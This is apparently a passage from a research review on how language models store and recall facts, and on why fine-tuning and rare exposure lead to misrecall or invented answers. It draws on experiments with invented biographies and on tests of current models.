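The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point where accuracy on separate development questions peaked, the model had learned most of the known facts in the fine-tuning data but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference. The unknown facts did harm when training continued until the model could answer every training question. After such training on unknown facts alone, the model's accuracy on highly known test facts was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. After full training on highly known facts, it was 98.4%.

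A simple formula described accuracy across the training mixtures:

Test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. Learning an unknown fact therefore reduced accuracy slightly more than learning a known fact increased it. The same pattern appeared, with smaller effects, on types of question that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

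The drop in accuracy on highly known facts is evidence that fine-tuning damaged the models' ability to answer questions they could answer before, not that it made them invent more often. The models never declined to answer, so they were already answering every question about unknown facts, and fine-tuning couldn't increase the number of those answers. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether the lost answers were still in the weights.

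Changing the answers to unknown training questions to "I don't know" reduced guessing. When half of the training facts were unknown, this change raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8% with early stopping. After full training, accuracy was still 61.8% with the new labels but fell to 38.8% without them. With early stopping, the model trained with the new labels answered only 58.7% of the questions, so its correct answers fell from 43.0% of all test questions to about 36%, and its wrong answers fell from 57.0% to about 22%.

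A habit of guessing may also explain some of the damage. If fine-tuning teaches a model to choose a plausible employer without using the name, the model may also guess for people whose employers it has stored. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, studied this in a simulation where they knew exactly what the model had seen. Each invented fact consisted of three tokens: a subject, a kind of attribute and its value. The questions used a different token for the kind of attribute, and the model had to learn during fine-tuning that the two tokens meant the same thing.

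Every fact in the fine-tuning and test questions had appeared in pretraining, but some subjects appeared far more often than others. Fine-tuning on the most common subjects gave about 10% better results than fine-tuning on the least common ones. This gap appeared even when the model could complete every fact in its original form, so these errors came from failing to extract stored facts. The gap grew when exposure was more unequal and shrank with longer pretraining.

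Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a one-layer transformer that combines information from the subject and the question token. They define a fact's salience, S, as how strongly the subject alone points to the right value. The model answers wrongly if the share of attention on the subject falls to d/S or below, where d is a constant. If d were 1, the model would get a fact with a salience of 10 wrong once attention on the subject fell to 10%, and a fact with a salience of 2 wrong once it fell to 50%.

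Fine-tuning on weakly stored facts moves attention away from the subject, because the subject barely helps predict the answer. The model then relies on the question token, which predicts only a generally plausible value. Fine-tuning on strongly stored facts has the opposite effect. In this account, the facts stay in the weights but the model stops using them, which is misrecall in the strict sense.

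Ghosal and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing 7-billion-parameter models on real questions, where they had to estimate how well the models knew each fact. Training on the better-known half of the facts gave accuracy 4% to 7% higher than training on the lesser-known half, depending on the test. But in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training on facts the model sometimes got right gave higher test accuracy (43.6%) than training on highly known facts (40.5%).

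### The *Biography-Reasoning* experiment

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, brought this question back to invented people. Their data set, *Biography-Reasoning*, has 3,000 of them, each with a birth year, death year, major and university. The experiment has three steps:

1. Continue pretraining an existing model, usually Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on biographies of 2,000 people.
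2. Fine-tune it on questions and answers about 1,000 of these people (the known group), about the 1,000 people it has never seen (the unknown group), or about a mixture.
3. Ask about the other 1,000 people from step 1 (the test group), who never appear in the fine-tuning questions.

Each known person had 50 differently worded biographies. Test people had between 5 and 50, to imitate the uneven coverage of real people. Unlike held-out people, test people had appeared in training, so any rise in errors about them measures damage to what the model had learned.

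Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the baseline model only on questions about known people. They then replaced the people in all the questions about one attribute with unknown people, leaving the questions about the other three attributes unchanged. They also asked 1,000 questions about real-world facts that the original model could give at least some of the time.

| Attribute taught with unknown people | Accuracy on that attribute, baseline | Accuracy on that attribute, after replacement | Accuracy on real-world questions, after replacement |
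|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by more than half, while accuracy on the other three fell much less. The harm also spread to real-world facts unrelated to the invented people. The baseline model answered 19.9% of the real-world questions correctly, which is already low for questions chosen because the original model could answer them, so the earlier training on invented people may also have done some damage.

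Larger models did no better. Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by 81% of its original value in an 8-billion-parameter model and by 74% in a 32-billion-parameter one, even though both were trained on the fine-tuning questions only once. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with real facts, where the average drop was 37%.

### A few unknown people can be enough

Dang and colleagues next replaced between 5% and 100% of the questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people. When they kept the remaining questions about known people, accuracy declined slowly at first, then sharply once unknown people dominated. When they removed those questions, accuracy fell severely even with only a few questions about unknown people. They conclude that a few new facts can do much harm if training includes no familiar examples of the same kind.

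This comparison also changes how many questions about the attribute the model is trained on. A model trained on only a few questions about majors might do badly even if all the people in them had appeared in pretraining. A run with the same small number of questions, all about people from pretraining, would separate the effect of having few questions from the effect of the people being new.

Training on reasoning questions caused similar damage. Dang and colleagues wrote 12 kinds, such as asking when the tenth anniversary of someone's death falls or whether two people attended the same university. The training answers stated the relevant facts before the conclusion. When the anniversary questions in the training data concerned unknown people, accuracy on such questions about test people fell from 67.7% to 9.1%. The damage spread much less to real-world questions here, with accuracy falling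 from 28.6% to an average of about 27.9%. Two of the 12 models did slightly better than the baseline.

The harm spread mainly between questions with similar wording. After training on a reasoning task with unknown people, accuracy on the same task fell by 25.6%. It fell by 16.6% on questions that shared most of the words but had a different meaning, such as asking whether a birth year was even instead of odd. On questions with the same meaning but different wording, it fell by only 6.7%. A model that has learned to guess after certain words may guess again when they appear in an unrelated question.

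### Less attention to the name

Dang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the model by measuring its attention to the person's name just before it produced a fact. Attention to the name and accuracy both fell as the share of unknown people grew. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' explanation, because an unknown person's name doesn't help the model predict the answer.

To test whether the change in attention caused the errors or was only correlated with them, Dang and colleagues also trained models with a strong penalty for changing the output of their attention layers. The penalty substantially reduced the damage to the affected attribute and to real-world facts. But on the real-world questions, accuracy improved even though attention to the names fell further than it had without the penalty. Attention layers therefore matter, but the amount of attention on the name can't fully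 explain the errors.

Zucchet and colleagues' model lost its facts while its attention patterns stayed stable, so the two studies seem to disagree. The difference may come from the training text. Zucchet and colleagues used biographies throughout, so their model could keep using the method it had already learned for getting from a name to a fact. Dang and colleagues introduced questions during fine-tuning, so their model still had to learn to use names in the new format. If the names in those questions were unfamiliar, training would have done little to teach it to use them. A model could also both overwrite stored facts and ignore the name.

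Dang and colleagues' remedy, *KnownPatch*, places a small number of questions about known people at the end of fine-tuning. In the hardest test, all the earlier questions were about unknown people. When the last 20% of the training data was about known people, the model was nearly as accurate on the test group as one fine-tuned only on known people, and slightly more accurate on real-world questions. Shuffling the same questions together worked less well, and even using only the last 5% for known people gave much better results than shuffling.

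The patch contained no facts about the test people, so the model couldn't have relearned their universities or birth years from it. Those facts must have survived the training on unknown people, so many of the errors the patch prevented would have been misrecalls. The patch even helped with an attribute it didn't cover, which suggests that it restored a general way of answering questions.

KnownPatch looks promising for preserving old facts, but developers who fine-tune a model on new facts usually want it to retain those too. After the standard three passes through the data, the model could answer only about half of the training questions about unknown people. The scores for KnownPatch cover the test group and real-world facts, so they don't show whether the patch makes the model retain fewer of the new facts. The study also doesn't measure invention, which would require adding a group of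 held-out people and letting the model decline to answer.

### Teaching the facts before the task

The harm from unfamiliar questions arises because the model has to learn an answer it can't know. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, avoid this by teaching the facts first. They use low-rank fine-tuning, whose corrections to the weights can be removed again:

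1. Train one correction, the knowledge module, on statements about invented people, each in several wordings.
2. Freeze the knowledge module. With it in place, train another correction, the skill module, to write biographies of those people or answer questions about them.
3. Remove the knowledge module and use the original model with only the skill module.

By step 2, the model has already learned every fact it needs, so training rewards it for using stored facts and never for guessing. After step 3, it should apply the same skill to the real facts it learned in pretraining.

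Liu and colleagues also trained several knowledge modules with different facts about the same people. One might contain only the birth year of the invented Avery Linwood, and another only her birthplace. The skill module had to learn to write a biography that included only the facts in whichever knowledge module was in place. This teaches the model to leave out facts it hasn't learned. The method requires invented people, because a model might already have learned a real person's birthplace in pretraining.

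Liu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on real subjects. The table gives the share of correct factual claims for biographies and medical summaries, and the share of correct answers for short questions.

| Fine-tuning method | Biographies | Medical summaries | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on real subjects | 32.7% | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| Invented data, without learning the facts first | 15.4% | 64.4% | 45.0% |
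| Prerequisite learning | 45.3% | 74.4% | 47.9% |

The method used only invented data for the biographies and summaries, and a mix of invented and real data for the short questions. For biographies, training on invented data improved accuracy with the first step but more than halved it without that step. Part of the gain came from making fewer claims, an average of 16.0 per biography instead of 20.8. But prerequisite learning also did best when Liu and colleagues compared models that wrote biographies of similar length. Better writing in the training data doesn't explain the result either. GPT-4 wrote the invented data, yet ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4's paraphrases of the real text reached only 34.8%.

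To check that the skill module was using stored facts, Liu and colleagues taught two new knowledge modules conflicting facts about people the skill module had never seen. In one, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist, and in the other, an architect. The model gave the answer from whichever module was in place about 95% of the time. The skill module had also kept almost none of the facts from its own training. Without the knowledge module, it correctly answered 4.0% of questions about the people in that training, about the same as a model that had never seen the invented data. A model trained on the invented data without the first step answered 58.0% correctly.

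The tests on real subjects can't show whether prerequisite learning mainly prevents misrecall or invention. The method also needs an extra step to make a model decline a direct question. Liu and colleagues left some facts out of a knowledge module and trained the skill module to answer "I don't know" when they were missing. The resulting model answered "I don't know" to 85.6% of unknown questions, barely more than the 85.3% achieved by training on real questions sorted into known and unknown. It still declined 33.6% of the questions it was judged to know, slightly less than the 35.5% with the other method.

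## How far do the results hold for models trained on real text?

Most of the models in these experiments are small and trained on little except short biographies, while commercial models are far larger and trained on trillions of tokens of mixed text. Six differences could keep these results from applying to commercial models, and each casts doubt on a different part of the evidence.

| Difference | In the experiments | Result most at risk |
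|---|---|---|
| Model size | Often 44 million to 700 million weights | The long plateau before a model learns about individuals |
| Repetition | Hundreds of passes over one short biography | The failure to extract stored facts |
| Independent attributes | A person's university gives no clue to the employer | The no-knowledge baseline as a test of storage |
| Names without associations | A surname gives no clue to a birthplace | Low confidence as a sign of invention |
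| Competing text | None in many runs | Capacity of 2 bits per parameter, and storage after about 25 exposures |
| Training to decline | Little or none | Confident inventions about held-out people |

Researchers have removed some of these differences one at a time. For example, Wang and colleagues linked surnames to birthplaces, and Gu and colleagues mixed biographies with web text. These experiments show which way a result may shift, but a commercial model differs from the laboratory models in all six ways at once.

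### Invented passages in an ordinary training run

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented facts into the pretraining of OLMo, an open model with 1 or 7 billion weights. They resumed training on OLMo's original text from copies of the model saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Every 100 steps, they replaced a small part of that text with passages GPT-4 had written about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars under a leader named Zorgon.

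The model saw some passages ten times in the same words, some in ten different wordings and some only once. After every training step, Chang and colleagues measured the log probability of missing phrases in three kinds of test sentence. One kind repeated a sentence from the passage, another paraphrased it, and the third required the model to combine several sentences.

The log probability jumped just after each exposure and then fell, but not all the way back, so the gains from ten exposures added up. The first exposure helped more than later ones. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. But a model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than one trained on fewer.

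To measure forgetting, they calculated how much of the total gain was left *t* steps after the peak that followed the last exposure:

Share retained = (ℓ_t − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ is the log probability of the missing phrase, and "before" means before the first exposure. The share is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model has lost everything it gained. Between two times t₁ and t₂, it fell by about *a* × log(t₂/t₁), where *a* is a constant. The model therefore lost as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. (Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula is a straight line against the logarithm of time.)

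Rewording usually slowed the forgetting. At the middle checkpoint, *a* for repeated sentences was 0.25 with identical passages and 0.21 with reworded ones. Identical passages gave larger immediate gains, even on paraphrased test sentences, but the two methods ended up about equal. Allen-Zhu and Li found a much larger benefit from rewording, but they tested models with questions, whereas Chang and colleagues had the model complete sentences, which is closer to the form in which it had learned the facts.

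If a model loses its whole gain before a fact comes up again, further exposures at the same interval won't help. Chang and colleagues estimate the longest useful interval by extending the fitted line to the point where no gain remains. Forgetting between exposures could also explain why about 3,000 widely spaced exposures taught a small model almost nothing in Gu and colleagues' experiment. Gu and colleagues attribute this result to competition for capacity. But when Chang and colleagues trained on batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, the longest useful interval became dozens of times shorter by their estimate, although the model's capacity hadn't changed, so forgetting probably matters too.

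The results also suggest that the plateau Zucchet and colleagues found occurs early in training, because OLMo gained from the first exposure. A model that has learned from hundreds of billions of tokens has presumably already formed the attention patterns that connect names with facts. The earliest copy of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo learned much less steadily than the later ones, which fits this explanation.

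A higher probability for "Zorgon" doesn't prove that the model has connected Zorgon with Mars, because it may have learned only that the name has become more common. Testing the model with the names of leaders from other invented passages would help show which it has learned.

### Biographies at set repetition counts

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, put invented biographies into the training text from the start. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained one model with the inserted texts and one without. The insertions also included book passages and test questions, and they chose at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. (Some of the smaller collections used fewer levels.)

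People whose biographies never appear serve as held-out people. To keep the counts accurate, Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts. The insertions together made up 0.08% of the shorter run and 0.016% of the longer one. In Gu and colleagues' mixtures, biographies often made up 20% or more.

Models memorized a text better when it made up a larger share of the training data, so the same number of copies had less effect in the longer run. A biography with 256 copies appears about once every 390 million tokens in the shorter run and once every 2 billion in the longer one. The difference in memorization supports the laboratory finding that the number of exposures alone doesn't determine what a model stores.

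Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during different phases of training in six more models with 1 billion parameters. The models could forget texts that didn't appear again, so a fact can end up in the "taught but not retained" row without any fine-tuning. To protect privacy, Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early in training and diluting it with more data. A developer who wants a model to remember rare facts would instead put them late in training and dilute them less.

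The biographies are also more realistic than those in bioS. Each has nine attributes, and the script picks a name to suit the person's nationality, so a model could guess a held-out person's nationality from the name, much as Wang and colleagues' models guessed birthplaces. But each biography also includes a long random identification code, which a model can't guess from the name and which lets experimenters trace mix-ups between people.

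Even the longer run used only a thirtieth as many tokens as the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. The main models were also trained on identical copies of each text, so they are better suited to studying memorized wording than extraction. Wei and colleagues trained a separate set of models on paraphrases.

### Fiction that looks like the web

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) uses more varied invented text. GPT-4o invented 100 events, listed the people and places involved, and described each event in news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blogs. It also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers tested models only on the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the document.

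They then continued training existing Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% web text. In one experiment, they picked a third of the events and left out every document about them. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose the right answer from four options.

| Questions | Before training on the fiction | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1,984 about events in the training text | 31.9% | 45.3% |
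| 1,052 about events left out | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on the events the model had seen and by 12.9 points on those it hadn't. The half-point difference could easily be due to chance. Training on web text alone brought no such improvement, so the fiction caused the gain, but the model can't have learned the facts about events whose documents it never saw.

The model had probably learned what right answers in this kind of fiction look like. For instance, the wrong option "Western and Eastern" appeared in nearly a third of the questions, and the model often preferred it at first. In each group, more than a quarter of the newly correct answers came from questions where the model had initially chosen this option. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found no clear difference between the questions the model learned to answer about the two groups of events.

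Without the omitted events, the improvement would have looked like evidence that the model had learned hundreds of facts. The random attributes in bioS largely prevent this mistake, because knowing what an employer's name looks like doesn't help a model choose among 263 employers. More realistic text gives a model more ways to guess, so a held-out group is more important.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained models on the plain lists of people, places and events from which GPT-4o had written the documents. The models memorized the lists almost completely but improved least on the questions. This agrees with the laboratory finding that varied text makes facts easier to extract. However, there were far fewer lists than documents, so the models went through each list many more times, and this repetition may partly explain the smaller improvement. The researchers leave open whether such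 fiction would have any effect if it made up 0.0005% of the training text instead of 5%.

### Counting exposures to real facts

Researchers can't choose how many times a model sees a real fact, but they can try to count. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and recorded which people, places and things each passage mentions. They used Wikipedia's links, a program that identifies names, and another that works out what expressions such as "the team" refer to. The resulting index can distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team.

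More than 97% of the passages retrieved with this index were relevant, even when the researchers retrieved many passages for each name. For a text search that also included nicknames and ignored capital letters, the figure fell to 27%. Someone investigating a wrong answer about a real person could therefore use such an index to estimate how often the right answer appeared in a model's training data.

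Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps on PopQA, a public set of questions about real people and things. They counted a fact as learned when the model's answer changed from wrong to right between tests, and as forgotten when it changed from right to wrong. The model learned more of the frequent facts, as the laboratory results would suggest, but it also forgot more of them. It learned 8% of the facts that appeared in 1 to 10 passages between tests, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000.

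The model had learned more of the frequent facts, so it had more of them to forget, which makes the forgetting less surprising. Some of the "forgotten" facts may also have stayed in the weights, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Lucky guesses could explain some of the changes too, especially for questions about someone's country or religion, which have few plausible answers.

The exposure counts are also approximate, because a passage can mention both France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital. Wording also seems to matter. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had more often appeared in passages that named both the subject and the answer instead of using a pronoun or description. This fits the laboratory explanation that a model must connect a fact with a name, but it is a correlation, and other differences between the facts could explain it.

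### What leading models store but can't recall

The gap between completing a text and answering questions about it also appears in existing models. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their test set, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions.

One of the facts is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model has stored it, Calderon and colleagues give the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist", and let it continue. They also give it the same passage followed by a question. The model attempts each task eight times, and they call a fact *encoded* if more than half of the gradable answers on either task are right.

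A fact counts as *known* only if the model answers four questions correctly without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band, each worded differently. The table gives the results for five of the models. "Reasoning" means the model writes intermediate text before its answer.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
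| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 about 34%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall, but at most a fifth of those they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that leading models are limited mainly by recall rather than by missing knowledge.

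Rare facts show the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most viewed pages but only 63.3% of those from the least viewed. The laboratory results on varied wording would predict this gap in recall if less popular subjects also appear in fewer different texts.

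### Could the passage give away the answer?

The encoding test gives a model far more information than the questions do. A typical passage has about 100 words, which the model might use to guess a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a language model reject facts with guessable answers, but they don't report how often a model can complete such passages about facts that weren't in its training data.

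The correction for lucky guesses in bioS can show how much this would matter. If *E* is the share of facts that pass the encoding test and *g* is the share of unstored facts that a model can guess from the passage, the stored share is:

*s* = (*E* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

GPT-5 passed on 95.3% of the facts. If it could correctly guess 20% of the facts it hadn't stored, it would have stored about 94%. If it could guess half of them, it would still have stored about 91%. The stored share would fall to 62%, the share it could recall without reasoning, only if it correctly guessed about 88% of the rest. That is implausible after the screening, especially since the smallest Gemma model passed on only 14% of the facts. A larger model guesses better, but the gap between storage and recall is probably real.

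The size of the gap depends more on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. By this standard, GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of the facts it had encoded, but only 17% on the two questions that asked for the fact in the same direction as the article.

The other two questions run in reverse, and failing them may not be a problem of recall. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest that a model may store each direction separately, in which case it may never have stored the reverse. Calderon and colleagues argue against this because the models had no particular trouble with reversed questions when given four options to choose from. However, a good multiple-choice score doesn't show that the reverse direction is stored, because a model given "Love and Money" as an option can check it in the original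 direction by recalling who played bass in that band.

Still, reversed questions caused much less trouble than in the experiments with invented facts. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts in reverse, compared with 83% in the original direction, whereas Berglund and colleagues' models almost never succeeded in reverse. Real training text often states a fact in both directions. Reasoning also cut the gap from 9 points to 2, perhaps because a model can think of several bands and check who plays bass in each.

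Calderon and colleagues compared results across all the facts and found that wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. If one wording helps with some facts and the other helps with just as many different facts, the totals will be the same even though many individual answers change. This result therefore may not conflict with that of Kim and colleagues, who found that a paraphrase often turned a wrong answer into a right one.

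### How reasoning may help recall

Models trained to reason gave right answers more consistently when they reasoned, and they also found some answers they had missed without reasoning. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning helps models recall stored facts, since merely trying a wider range of answers would make them less consistent. Step-by-step prompting did make the larger Gemma models, which had no special training in reasoning, less consistent. They became more likely to give at least one right answer in eight tries but less likely to be right every time.

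The biography experiments suggest one way this could work. A model that has linked Anya's employer to her other attributes might recall the employer by writing out those attributes first. Calderon and colleagues similarly suggest that a model might recall a band's early history before naming the club where it first played.

Reasoning could also help a model infer an answer from other facts. The WikiProfile questions don't require this, and facts that hadn't passed the encoding test rarely became known through reasoning. But a model that hasn't stored one fact about a band may also lack the related facts needed to infer it, so this comparison can't rule out inference.

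### What a Wikipedia sample leaves out

The 95% to 98% figure applies to facts that Calderon and colleagues chose because models were likely to have stored them. They needed such facts to test small models too. They also dropped facts with ambiguous questions, several possible answers or no suitable reverse question, and kept only 2,150 of 5,000 candidates.

Even the least viewed subjects in the sample have a Wikipedia article. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in training data, and other websites often repeat its content. But if someone's birthday appears only once, in a conference biography, the training data may not include it, or may include it too rarely for a model to retain it.

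WikiProfile therefore gives good reason to suspect misrecall when a leading model gets a prominent fact wrong. It provides little evidence about wrong answers concerning obscure people, where invention may be much more common. It also doesn't measure whether models decline to answer when they have stored nothing, because the grading excludes responses that don't attempt an answer.

### Signs of knowledge inside a model

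Another way to separate ignorance from error is to compare a model's answers with its activations. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked models the same questions repeatedly to find which ones they could answer. They then asked those they could answer again, in prompts that tend to cause mistakes, such as ones containing examples of wrong answers. Any errors were therefore on questions the model had been able to answer correctly before.

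Classifiers trained on the models' activations could distinguish these errors from errors on questions the models seemed unable to answer. The second group is harder to interpret because, like Kim and colleagues' confabulations, it can include errors about facts the models had stored but that none of the questions brought out. Experiments with invented people could show whether the activations differ between those facts and facts the model was never taught.

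Existing models also seem to have an internal signal for familiar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) broke down the activations of Gemma models into separate components. Some components respond to familiar names of athletes, films, songs and cities, and others respond to unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the components for unfamiliar names could make a chat model decline to answer questions about well-known subjects, while strengthening those for familiar names could make it invent details about unknown ones.

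Unlike Zucchet and colleagues' models, which were not trained to decline questions, a chat model can use a sign that a name is unfamiliar to avoid inventing an answer. But a model can recognize a name without having stored a particular fact about the person. It may have seen Adam Kalai's name on many research papers without ever seeing his birthday. If the familiar name makes it less likely to decline, it may be more likely to invent a date for him than for someone it has never come across.

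### Which findings carry over

The evidence from larger models and more realistic text confirms some of the laboratory findings and changes the size of others.

| Laboratory finding | Evidence from larger models or more realistic text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A model can store a fact but fail to give it in answer to a question | Leading models complete passages about facts they can't recall (Calderon and colleagues) | Confirmed |
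| How often a fact comes up matters, as well as the total number of exposures | The same number of copies has less effect in a longer run (Wei and colleagues) | Confirmed |
| Models can lose facts they have learned | Gains fade after each exposure (Chang and colleagues) | Confirmed |
| Training on one fixed biography per person leaves most questions unanswered | GPT-5 fails on 17% to 35% of encoded facts, depending on the test | Changed in degree |
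| Models almost never answer reversed questions | GPT-5 answers most of them, but fewer than direct questions | Changed in degree |
| Exposures during an early plateau leave little trace | A model with long pretraining gains from the first exposure | Changed in degree |
| Confident inventions about held-out people appear as a model learns about others | No comparable measurement in the studies above | Untested |
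| Varied text about some people makes facts about others easier to extract | No comparable measurement in the studies above | Untested |

The findings about fine-tuning fall between these groups. Gekhman and colleagues found similar effects with real questions, as did Kang and colleagues, but both teams had to estimate what their models already knew. The link between the monofact rate and false statements also hasn't been tested on a commercial model, since outsiders can't count the facts in its training text or check everything it writes.

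Researchers could test the finding about held-out people on the models that Wei and colleagues have published. At several points in training, they could measure the attribute loss on the biographies with zero copies, using the models without insertions as a control. If the loss on the random codes rose above the control's as the model learned other people's codes, confident invention would accompany learning in an 8-billion-parameter model too. They could then fine-tune the model to decline questions about some of the held-out people and see whether it also declined questions about the rest.
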